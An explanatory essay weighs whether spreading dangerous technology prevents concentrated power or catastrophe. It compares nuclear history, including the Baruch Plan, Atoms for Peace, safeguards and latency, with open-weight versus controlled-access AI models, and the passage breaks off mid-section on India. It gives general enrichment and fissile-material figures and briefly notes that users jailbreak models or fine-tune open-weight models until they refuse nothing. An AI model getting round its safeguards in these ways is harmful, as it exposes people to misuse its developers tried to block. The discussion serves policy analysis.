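# Does spreading a dangerous technology prevent concentrated power or catastrophe? The nuclear record and access to frontier AI

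## What does it mean to spread or to control a dangerous technology?

Nuclear fission and advanced artificial intelligence are both dual-use technologies, meaning that they serve both peaceful and destructive purposes. A reactor produces both electricity and plutonium. An AI model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair those flaws and the people who exploit them. The first developer of such a technology has to decide how far to let it spread to others, a process known as diffusion.

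Governments have faced that decision over nuclear energy since 1945. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under one international authority. The plan failed, and from 1953 the United States instead helped other countries start civil nuclear programmes through Atoms for Peace. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, now face a comparable choice. They can publish a model for anyone to run, or keep it on their own computers and let people use it remotely.

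In both debates, some people claim that wide diffusion prevents power concentration, in which one or a few actors can impose their will on the rest without effective checks. People also disagree about how diffusion affects the risk of catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of nuclear war or a mass-casualty attack, whether by intent, by accident or through loss of control. Some think wide diffusion prevents catastrophe because many holders deter one another, while others think it causes catastrophe because every new holder adds a chance of disaster.

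Advocates of diffusion often treat the claim about power and the claim about safety as one. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, asks in an August 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, whether a few institutions or everyone will hold AI of more than human ability. A passage quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* offers "balance of power as the foundation of safety". On this view, an even spread of power produces safety. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replied in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that a stable balance is far from assured. Cold War strategists made careers out of finding a stable balance between largely two players, and Wroe sees little hope of finding one among 8.3 billion. He also points out that Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from the strategy. If so, Zuckerberg already accepts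 at least one case in which wide access does not produce safety.

### Power and danger can move separately

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes between the two effects: models that anyone can download distribute power but have more potential for misuse, while some models could concentrate a great deal of power if their developers keep them closed. The nuclear record includes a plausible example of every combination of the two effects.

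Power can become more evenly distributed while danger falls. Britain and France built their own nuclear forces, and NATO holds that their separate centres of decision-making strengthen deterrence because an attacker must consider how London and Paris, as well as Washington, would respond. But NATO is judging its own members' weapons, so its view shows little more than that this combination is conceivable.

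Power can also become more evenly distributed while danger rises. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the 1946 American study on which the Baruch Plan drew, expected the United States to lose its monopoly and warned that its advantage might then become a disadvantage, because the bomb favours whoever strikes by surprise. A rival with its own bomb checks American power, but it can also start a nuclear war.

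Japan's experience suggests that a dangerous capability can spread with little visible effect on either concentrated power or catastrophe. Japan's Cabinet Office reported in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) that the country had about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, a material used to make nuclear bombs, at the end of 2025. Of this, 9.9 tonnes were in Japan. International inspectors concluded in June 2026 that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Japan has no nuclear arsenal to check its neighbours' power, and it has not set off a nuclear crisis.

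In Iran, the spread of nuclear technology increased danger without evening out power. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren calculated in May 2026 that further processing could turn this stock into material for 11 to 14 weapons. This capability did not protect Iran from those strikes or from the American and Israeli attacks that began on 28 February 2026. Holdren judges that Iran's incentives to build a bomb are now surely greater.

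The four examples show that the effect of spreading a technology on concentrated power can't be inferred from its effect on the risk of catastrophe, or the reverse, though four are too few to show which combination is usual. Proof that spreading a technology weakened a monopoly would not show whether it made catastrophe more or less likely, nor would a long peace among many holders show that power had become more equal.

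### What spreads, and who holds it

A dangerous technology can spread as knowledge, as materials and equipment, or as a finished weapon or model, and these spread at very different speeds. Knowledge spreads fastest. Within a year of Hiroshima, the Acheson-Lilienthal report observed that competent scientists throughout the world already knew the principal findings behind the bomb. Reactors and uranium plants spread more slowly because they are large, expensive and hard to hide, and the finished weapon has spread least.

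Controls can apply to each layer. According to the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, cover nuclear material, equipment and technology. A separate part covers dual-use goods and software. The Acheson-Lilienthal group concluded that every stage from raw material to weapon needs some control because no single checkpoint would be reliable enough.

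AI has similar layers: research findings and training methods, then chips and data centres, then the trained model. Sharing one layer does not give people the others. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in August 2026 that open models only partly address the concentration of power because people still need computing power to train and run them (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic sells access to closed models, so Amodei has a stake in the matter, but open models do require computing power.

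One actor, a shared authority or many independent actors may hold the technology at any layer. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The Baruch Plan would have created a shared authority. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and each can decide for itself whether to use them.

A holder, in this sense, is someone who can use the technology without another party's permission. A chatbot can have hundreds of millions of users but only one holder, the company that can cut any of them off. Iran's nuclear power reactor at Bushehr works similarly. Russia supplied the reactor, delivers its fuel and takes the fuel away after use, so Iran gets the electricity without keeping the spent fuel. This is conditional sharing, which means giving access to a technology's benefits in return for inspection, restraint or other terms.

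### Why civil and military nuclear work overlap

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. When a neutron strikes a nucleus in one of these materials, the nucleus splits and releases more neutrons, which split other nuclei. A reactor runs this chain reaction slowly, and a bomb runs it in an instant.

Natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In a modern plant, thousands of centrifuges spin a gas containing uranium, and each one removes a little of the slightly heavier uranium-238 before passing the gas to the next. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to around 5 per cent. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as highly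 enriched, and weapon designers prefer more than 90 per cent.

The distance from 5 to 90 per cent looks long, but most of the labour comes before it. About one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235. At 5 per cent the figure is one in 20, so the plant has already removed most of the unwanted atoms. Holdren works this through in separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort:

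- To make 1 kg of uranium at 93 per cent, a plant needs 19.7 kg of reactor fuel at 5 per cent as its starting material.
- Each kilogram of that fuel has already taken 7.29 units of work, which comes to about 144 units in all.
- The last stretch, from 5 to 93 per cent, takes only 58 more.

Enriching uranium to the level of ordinary reactor fuel takes 71 per cent of the work needed to make bomb material. Enriching it to 60 per cent, the level Iran reached, takes 97 per cent of the work. One large power reactor needs about 2,900 modern centrifuges to supply its fuel. On Holdren's figures, the same machines could enrich enough uranium each year for about 15 bombs of the simplest design, or about twice as many of a more efficient one.

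The other route produces plutonium. Inside a working reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over hours and days. Some of this plutonium splits and adds to the reactor's output, and the rest stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing separates the plutonium from the waste, so that operators can reuse it as reactor fuel or a government can put it into weapons. This step matters so much because plutonium is far harder to use while it is still in spent fuel. Japan's reactor sites hold about 175 tonnes of plutonium in spent fuel, many times the country's domestic stock of separated plutonium.

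The IAEA estimates that a state might make a bomb from 8 kg of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. By that measure, the 9.9 tonnes of separated plutonium in Japan would be enough for more than 1,200 bombs. If a state had its workshops and the rest of the bomb ready, the agency estimates that it would need one to three weeks to turn separated plutonium in fuel powder into metal parts for a weapon, one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent.

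The Acheson-Lilienthal report described the same overlap, calling peaceful and military development "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". However, a country that imports its fuel and has no enrichment or reprocessing plant gains trained engineers and spent fuel, but no material ready for a bomb. A weapons programme must also design and build the device, which Holdren estimates would take a month to a year once it has the material.

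Because the same plants can serve civil or weapons programs, outsiders have to watch how a state uses them. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting meant to show that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. IAEA inspectors check records, take samples, and fit seals and cameras. They aim to detect a diversion early enough to deter it, but the agency concedes that it cannot provide absolute assurance. Inspectors can report a diversion but cannot stop a government from going ahead with it.

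A state has nuclear latency if it could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has not. Proliferation is the further step of pursuing or acquiring them. Most states that sought nuclear weapons tried to build enrichment or reprocessing plants in secret. Carlson (2022) notes that a state can also build these plants openly, as part of a civil fuel industry, and decide later how to use them. In the RSIS commentary *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), Alvin Chew lists Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as states that enrich uranium but do not intend to make weapons.

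Analysts usually measure latency as time. The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers aimed, for at least ten years, to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb (Congressional Research Service, *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, 2026). Latency is also much more common than proliferation. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that developed the capacity to build a bomb between 1939 and 2012, 10 of which later acquired arsenals. It also reports preliminary evidence that other states are less likely to target a latent state in a military dispute. If that holds up, equipment alone can shift power a little before anyone builds a weapon.

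### Two arrangements called "nuclear sharing"

"Nuclear sharing" covers two unrelated practices, both dating from 1953. Civil nuclear sharing is the supply of reactors, fuel, training and know-how to other states for peaceful use. Atoms for Peace was the major early programme. The supplier hands over no weapon, but the knowledge and equipment may bring the recipient closer to latency.

NATO nuclear sharing is almost the reverse. It has put weapons in more countries without increasing the number that can use them independently. The United States stations finished nuclear bombs with its allies, whose crews train to deliver them from their own aircraft. It committed nuclear weapons to the alliance in July 1953, and the first arrived in Europe in September 1954, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). A December 1957 proposal for allied stockpiles kept the weapons in American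 custody and allowed only the US president to authorize their use. NATO still describes American control as "absolute". The Aviationist (2026) names six host countries (Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United Kingdom) and reports talks about adding more. Belgium can decline to fly the mission, but it cannot use an American bomb on its own authority.

"Nuclear sharing" can refer to more than one arrangement, so anyone who cites it as a precedent for giving AI to everyone needs to say which one they mean. NATO's version resembles a company letting customers use a model on the company's terms.

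### Model weights, open release and controlled access

An AI model such as the one behind a chatbot consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output for any input. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but anyone who has the files containing the weights and adequate hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

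An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes this from "open source" in the strict sense, because developers often attach restrictive licences or withhold the training data. Someone who has the weights but not the data and methods cannot rebuild the model from scratch, so the developer has shared the finished product but only part of the knowledge behind it.

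Under controlled access, the weights stay with the developer or an approved host, and people send requests over the internet. The host can monitor requests, refuse some and cut off a user. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights but kept Muse Spark closed. The Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) describes the two models as nearly identical, but they differ in who can change or withdraw them.

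Users can trick both open and closed models into giving harmful answers with prompts called "jailbreaks". With open weights, they can go further and fine-tune the model, training it on new examples until it no longer refuses anything. People have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A developer can patch a closed model or take it offline if it proves hazardous, but cannot recall the copies of an open one.

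Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, so the decision depends on an estimate of the risk made beforehand. The usual measure is marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model that only provides information found in any library adds almost none, even if its answers look alarming. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that open weights increase competition and give more people a say in how AI develops. It treats those benefits as reasons to take openness seriously, but makes the release of any particular model depend on its marginal risks.

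## What would the Baruch Plan have centralised, and why did it fail?

In 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project. He met Churchill in May and Roosevelt in August. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises his memorandum for Roosevelt, which warned of a postwar arms race and argued that only international control could prevent it. Control would rest on openness. States would exchange all their information, their scientists would work together, and there would be some guarantee of common security. Bohr did not say who would inspect what, or in which order states would give up their advantages. He thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt left the meeting wondering whether Bohr was a security risk.

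Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior managers of American wartime science, gave more practical reasons for openness that September. They thought other countries could catch up within four years, that the United States could not control the world's uranium supply, and that too much secrecy might start an arms race with the Soviet Union. If the secret could not last, the United States would lose little by sharing the science early.

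After Hiroshima the American government accepted part of this argument. In November 1945 it joined Britain and Canada in offering to share basic science, but held back industrial know-how until safeguards existed, because much of it could also be used to make weapons. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and the United States needed a proposal for it. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. They finished their plan in March. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, did most to shape it.

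### Why the consultants wanted ownership as well as inspection

The consultants rejected the obvious arrangement, a treaty in which every country promised not to build bombs and inspectors checked compliance. Peaceful and military work overlap, so an inspector at a mine or a reactor would have to judge what the owners meant to do with the product.

The consultants also had practical objections, which Wu sets out in *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress. Inspection would take a great many people, and the consultants expected Americans to find foreign inspectors as obnoxious as people in other countries would. Good scientists would not want to do police work, and inspectors who did no research would soon know less than the people they were inspecting. Above all, countries that ran their own dangerous plants would suspect one another of cheating, which would give each a reason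 to cheat first.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed changing what counted as a violation. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, for example, inspectors have to follow the ore and work out how it is used. If only an international agency may mine it, any other mine is a violation, or "red light", from the day it opens, whatever its owner intends. The same goes for a reactor that makes plutonium.

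The consultants called the agency the Atomic Development Authority. It alone would mine uranium and thorium, run the plants that made fissile material, and do research on atomic explosives. Countries would keep the activities the consultants considered safe, including most research and certain power reactors, under licence and with light inspection. The Authority would also run its own laboratories so that it could recognise new dangers. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded that the line between safe and dangerous work was not sharp and might move in either direction.

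The position of that line depended on the consultants' belief that a supplier could "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in another isotope of the same element. The fuel would still run a reactor but would be no good for a bomb. Chemistry cannot separate isotopes, so the consultants expected that a country would need a large plant and a lot of skill to remove the added one. Other scientists and Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, attacked the idea almost at once. Wu observed in 1972 that nobody had yet shown it to work in practice.

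Denaturing had some basis for uranium, since ordinary reactor fuel contains too much uranium-238 to explode. But making that fuel already takes most of the enrichment work that a bomb needs, and the fuel produces plutonium in the reactor. Without reliable denaturing, national power reactors belonged in the dangerous category, and the Authority would have had to own most of the world's nuclear power industry or rely on the kind of inspection that the consultants distrusted.

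### One owner, many sites

In 1946 all the large plants for making bomb material were in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* admitted that other countries' only protection against those plants was American good intentions or secret programmes of their own. It therefore proposed that the Authority build similar plants elsewhere, following a "strategic balance" among nations that the founding charter would fix in advance.

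One of the consultants explained the balance through a story, reproduced by Wu, about an imaginary country called Ruritania. Ruritania's ruler sends soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff and seize the plant on his territory. The Authority can't stop him, since any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. But everyone knows at once, and he still needs about a year to produce a bomb. The other members go to war with conventional weapons, attacking the plant first, and they can take over the plants on their own soil if they need bombs themselves. To lengthen the warning, the Authority would keep its stocks of bomb material small and design its plants to be as hard as possible to convert. Baruch was less confident and put the warning at three months to a year.

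The plan would have made the Authority the only lawful owner of the technology while dispersing the physical means of making bombs. Each country that hosted the Authority's plants would have gained some capacity to build weapons, which it had promised not to use. The Soviet Union had no such plants in 1946, so the plan would have spread the technology there. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that any scheme of international control would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly, because the United States would have to hand over its knowledge and eventually some of its plants.

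So the Baruch Plan is a poor example of pure central control, because its designers relied on several countries being able to arm themselves as a check on any one that cheated. That check protected the countries with plants, but a small country without one would have had to trust the others. The consultants claimed only that the major powers would have no need to feel insecure. And in a crisis, several governments could easily have spent the year of warning racing to build the first bomb.

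### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch had no wish to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. The plan that he put to the Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 kept the Authority but differed from the consultants' version in several ways:

- **The veto.** Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block its decisions. Baruch proposed that none of them should be able to block the punishment of a country that broke the atomic agreement.
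- **Punishment.** He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The consultants had proposed no penalties, because they thought the question too political for technical advisers.
- **Private and national industry.** The consultants wanted the Authority to own and run every uranium mine. Mining executives lobbied against this, and Baruch left mining and refining to companies and governments under the Authority's supervision.
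- **The order of steps.** A survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones, would come first, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe treat this as a central element of Baruch's plan, but it was not much of a change. The consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job.

Baruch's main concern was the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary Henry Wallace all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the real sanction was war, and the other powers could go to war whether or not the Security Council had voted for it.

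Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal that put the steps in the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees would then work out how to exchange information and make sure everyone complied. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Soviet delegates later accepted periodic inspections of declared plants, but they refused to have inspectors stationed permanently in their country and proposed almost nothing to deal with hidden plants.

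In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report that followed the American proposals closely, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council. The Commission sent the report to the Council on 31 December, and the Council sent the problem back in March 1947. According to Wu, the Soviet Union cast a formal veto only in the summer of 1948, against a resolution approving all of the Commission's reports. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the endorsement was not binding. The talks stopped in November 1949.

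### Why the talks failed

One explanation is that Stalin, who was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, would not have traded it for anything on offer. The plan would have freed the Soviet Union from the fear of an American surprise attack, but only if it abandoned its chance to catch up with the United States. Stalin also opposed any foreign inspection, which could have shown the Americans which sites to bomb and would have revealed how badly the war had weakened the Soviet Union. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not either. This is one man's memory, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians have had much less evidence on the Soviet side than on the American. But Gromyko's account fits the fact that the Soviet bomb project continued throughout the talks.

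A second explanation puts more weight on the American terms. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Acheson's covering letter to the consultants' plan left open when the United States would stop making bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* promised that if the scheme collapsed halfway, Americans would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". These reassurances to Americans were bound to alarm the Soviet Union. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that it was being asked to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. The United States also tested an atomic bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific, less than a month after the talks opened.

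The Americans had reason to worry too. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly 7 million people, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces. Bush argued that giving up the American bombs in a single step would leave the Soviet Union the stronger military power. Gradual disarmament would have favoured the United States, and nobody found a sequence that favoured neither side. Zaidi and Dafoe also find it hard to imagine any inspection system that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

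Both sides were also cynical. By mid-1946 the American government had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda, along with any information it could gather about the American programme. Historians largely agree that Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a weaker one because it expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Groves was telling people that the Soviet Union needed twenty years to build a bomb, although Bush and Conant had correctly estimated three or four. Oppenheimer later called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (quoted in Summerscales, *The Race to Nonproliferation*, 2026). But the cynicism looks more like a result of the other two problems than a separate cause, because officials who thought agreement was impossible looked for other benefits from the talks.

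Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan's failure had so many causes that removing one would probably not have changed the result. They doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have saved it. If so, Baruch's changes made agreement less likely but were not the reason it failed. They think control might have succeeded only in unlikely circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, if there had been much less conflict over Europe and Asia, or if the two powers had been equal in both conventional and nuclear strength. Some historians are more hopeful. Wu reports one suggestion that the Soviet Union might have softened on inspectors if the United States had accepted its sphere of influence in Eastern Europe, but adds that nobody can prove or disprove it.

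Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, so people should not treat that outcome as the main evidence from it. The same caution applies to citing the Baruch Plan for or against a similar authority for AI. The plan's failure shows how hard it was for two rivals to agree when one of them already had the weapon, but because the governments never created the Authority, it can't show whether an international owner would have kept the world safe.

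### What the American monopoly was worth

The United States kept its monopoly during the negotiations, but it had very few bombs. A January 1946 war plan assumed that the air force had 196, when the whole country had about seven. By the end of 1947 the country had 13. The stockpile was so secret that Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him its size that year. A 1946 law also barred the government from sharing industrial nuclear information, even with allies.

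This monopoly gave the United States less influence than the idea of concentrated power might suggest. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, became more willing to cooperate in late 1945 after he found that the bomb was not helping him bargain with Soviet diplomats. Over the next four years, communist governments consolidated their hold on much of Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Wu concludes that the bomb was too powerful to use in such disputes. The small size of the stockpile may have mattered as much, and those four years are weak evidence of what a country could do with a monopoly and hundreds of bombs.

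The monopoly was also dangerous because everyone expected it to end. Several American generals favoured war before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war, and one listener remembered him recommending a nuclear attack. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why no such war happened, some of which had little to do with restraint. The public was tired of war, the United States had too few bombs and did not know where to aim them, and officials were too confident in their lead to feel much urgency.

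The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The test ended the American monopoly and the argument for striking before the Soviet Union had any bombs, but it also pushed the United States to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Who would have controlled the Authority?

Had both governments accepted the plan and kept to it, no country would have owned atomic weapons, fissile material or the plants that make it. Power among nations would have been more even than it was in 1946. But a single body would have owned all of these, so the plan's effect on concentrated power would have depended on who controlled that body.

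The Authority could not have defended even its own plants, so it could not have ruled by force. Its influence would have come from its licences, its fuel and its right to send people into every member country. Gromyko complained that it would interfere in the internal life of states. The majority on the Atomic Energy Commission tried to meet this objection in 1947. They described the Authority as a trustee for the countries that signed, and they wanted the treaty to set how plants and stocks would be distributed, so that the Authority could not decide this. The consultants had asked for a staff from many nations and warned against centralising more than security required.

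The Authority would still have needed a supervisor. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggested that a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, oversee it much as a congressional committee oversees a government agency. If the veto applied, the five permanent members could protect themselves from the rules while enforcing them on everyone else. Without the veto, control would pass to whoever could assemble a majority, which in 1946 was the United States. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised his country's delegation, predicted that any controlling organisation would probably be American in reality. Votes of ten to none and forty to six made that a reasonable fear.

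The consultants also avoided saying what would happen to the existing bombs. Baruch proposed destroying them, but others wanted the United Nations to keep them and police the world with them. If it had kept them, whoever directed the United Nations would have had a nuclear monopoly with no likely rival, a greater concentration of power than the one the plan was meant to end.

The case for the plan is stronger on preventing catastrophe. If it had worked, no government would have had bombs ready to launch, and there would have been no race to 10,000 of them. But agreement alone would not have made it work. The consultants counted on fuel that nobody could easily turn into a weapon, and on uranium being rare enough for one body to control. Prospectors soon found uranium in unexpected places, and Summerscales notes that by the 1950s it was too plentiful for anyone to control all the mines. This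 made unlicensed mining a less reliable warning, because somebody had to know where to look for it.

In 1957 governments created an international nuclear agency, the IAEA, but its job was to inspect plants that belonged to individual countries, and the consultants had thought such inspection insufficient by itself. The agency grew out of Atoms for Peace, under which the United States stopped trying to keep reactor technology to itself and began sharing it abroad.

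## How did Atoms for Peace spread nuclear capability?

The United States tried secrecy first. In August 1946, while the UN was still debating the Baruch Plan, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act. It made the whole American nuclear programme secret and put it under a national Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Private companies could not own or use nuclear fuel, as Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* notes. The AEC's licensing rules effectively banned nuclear exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, and the government also tried to buy up the world's uranium and thorium.

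Secrecy did not stop countries that were already close to nuclear capability. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime American project, tested one in October 1952. Canada and France also had reactors. By 1951 Britain and Canada were offering other countries radioisotopes, radioactive materials made in reactors for medicine and research, on easier terms than the United States (Krige, *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*). Secrecy probably still slowed countries with no reactor and no friendly supplier, which were most of the world in 1953.

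### Why Eisenhower gave up secrecy

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations on 8 December 1953 that the nuclear powers "make joint contributions" of uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would distribute them for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation.

The proposal was partly an attempt at arms control. Early that year, a panel under Robert Oppenheimer had warned that the Soviet Union might soon have enough bombs to cripple the United States in one surprise attack. In August the Soviet Union tested a weapon of about 400 kilotons, some 20 times as powerful as its first. According to NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a shared fuel bank was meant to prevent such an attack. The United States had far more fissile material than the Soviet Union, so it could give away a large amount and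 keep its lead, while an equal Soviet contribution would leave the Soviet Union too little for a crippling attack. The scheme needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, and Eisenhower called it "Baruch by the backdoor".

Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC, doubted that the contributions would ever be large enough to matter. The two countries never made any joint contributions (Sokolski 2024, *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*). That part of the plan, which was meant to reduce arsenals, failed, but the plan still spread reactors.

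Eisenhower also wanted a peaceful programme as propaganda, to draw attention away from a military strategy that relied on nuclear weapons. The American stockpile grew from 841 weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960. Krige links the initiative to the outcry over Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but misdates the test to March 1953. It took place in March 1954, after the speech, so the outcry can't explain the speech, though it may explain why officials pushed the programme so hard afterwards.

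Influence abroad probably mattered more than either of these once the exports began. American officials expected the Soviet Union to start offering reactors to developing countries, and they wanted to do so first. About twenty new states had formed in the decade after 1945, and many were neutral in the Cold War. The United States also needed foreign uranium, and three of its suppliers, Belgium, Argentina and Brazil, were among the first countries to receive help.

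The commercial case was weaker. General Electric and Westinghouse would not develop power reactors without financial guarantees, and the government thought American reactors were unlikely to produce electricity at a competitive price for a decade or more. Officials hoped exports and national prestige would persuade industry to invest anyway.

### From secret reports to working reactors

Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954. It let American companies build reactors and sell nuclear technology abroad if the buyer's government promised not to use it for weapons. The AEC then began releasing its technical reports. By February 1956 it had reviewed 25,000 of them, releasing about a third to the public and another quarter to engineers in industry with a limited clearance.

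Much of this material came out at a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, which drew more than 1,400 delegates from 73 countries. The American delegation contributed over 550 papers, which included full engineering details of reactors running or under construction. It also flew in a working reactor, which 50,000 people came to see. At a trade fair in the city, 50 British and 16 American companies advertised nuclear products.

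The most sensitive disclosure at Geneva came from France, which, NuclearPolicy101 reports, shared all it knew about extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had wanted to keep any national government from doing this work. A government still needed money and skilled chemists to build a reprocessing plant, but it no longer had to work out the chemistry itself.

The United States supplied reactors and fuel through bilateral agreements. Turkey signed the first research agreement in June 1955, and there were two dozen by that August and 39 by 1961. A typical agreement provided reactor designs and up to 6 kg at a time of uranium enriched to 20 per cent. That amount contains 1.2 kg of uranium-235, about a twentieth of what the IAEA now counts as enough for a bomb, so no single delivery was enough to make one. Suppliers later exported more dangerous fuel. Argonne National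 Laboratory's *Argonne-Led Effort Shrinks Global Nuclear Weapons Risk* (2022) traces hundreds of research reactors to the 1953 speech. The laboratory has since spent years helping to convert such reactors to fuel less useful for weapons.

The program also spread knowledge. Within a year of the speech, the United States was training foreign scientists at a new school at Argonne, near Chicago, and it also gave away technical libraries. Trained scientists are harder to track than fuel, and no agreement could require a country to return what its scientists had learned.

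Sharing also helped the United States learn about other countries' nuclear research. Its earlier radioisotope programme, which began in 1947, had required foreign laboratories to report on their work every six months and to admit visiting scientists. At Geneva, American scientists could judge how far their Soviet counterparts had got. Krige concludes that openness and surveillance went together. But a supplier can only monitor recipients this way if it can inspect their work, and some of the most important agreements of the 1950s gave it no right to do so.

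### An agency without custody of the fuel

When American officials presented the plan in Moscow in March 1954, the Soviet side asked how the United States expected to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by helping countries build power reactors, which make plutonium. Strauss had suggested protecting the fuel in the bank by diluting it so heavily that a bomb's worth would fill a supertanker. Neither he nor Eisenhower had considered the plutonium the reactors would produce.

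A State Department study then recommended that the new agency run fuel plants shared by several countries, so that none would need its own enrichment or reprocessing. In 1956 the American negotiator, James Wadsworth, made a more modest proposal that any country receiving a power reactor through the agency hand over its spent fuel for safekeeping. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, and the US government told Wadsworth to give way. The IAEA began in July 1957 with the right to inspect the projects it helped, but without custody of their plutonium.

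Washington conceded partly because it wanted an agency quickly and thought economical nuclear power was far off. It was also willing to tolerate some risk that governments would divert nuclear material to weapons. Members of Congress heard at hearings in 1957 and 1958 that even strict inspection might fail to account for up to 10 per cent of nuclear fuel production. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, admitted at the United Nations that a government might secretly divert enough material for "20, 40, or even 50 multi-megaton bombs". Stassen thought this tolerable because the existing nuclear powers would deter anyone who had only a few weapons. Wadsworth had already said in public that even one more weapon could start a nuclear war. The two disagreed about whether having many holders makes catastrophe less likely, and the safeguards of the 1950s relied on Stassen's view.

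Other American officials knew the exports were risky. In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, the AEC's senior scientific adviser, warned the State Department that without effective controls "even a country like India" would go into "the weapons business" once it could make plutonium. American rules ordinarily required countries to return used fuel to the United States for processing. The Arms Control Association judges that the government did not enforce its rules strictly, and that other suppliers had looser ones.

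### How India made a bomb from a research reactor

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme and presided at the Geneva conference, was already lobbying for American material. In May 1955 the United States offered India a standard research reactor. Bhabha declined and asked instead for a power reactor without the usual safeguards, which he called "onerous", but the Americans refused.

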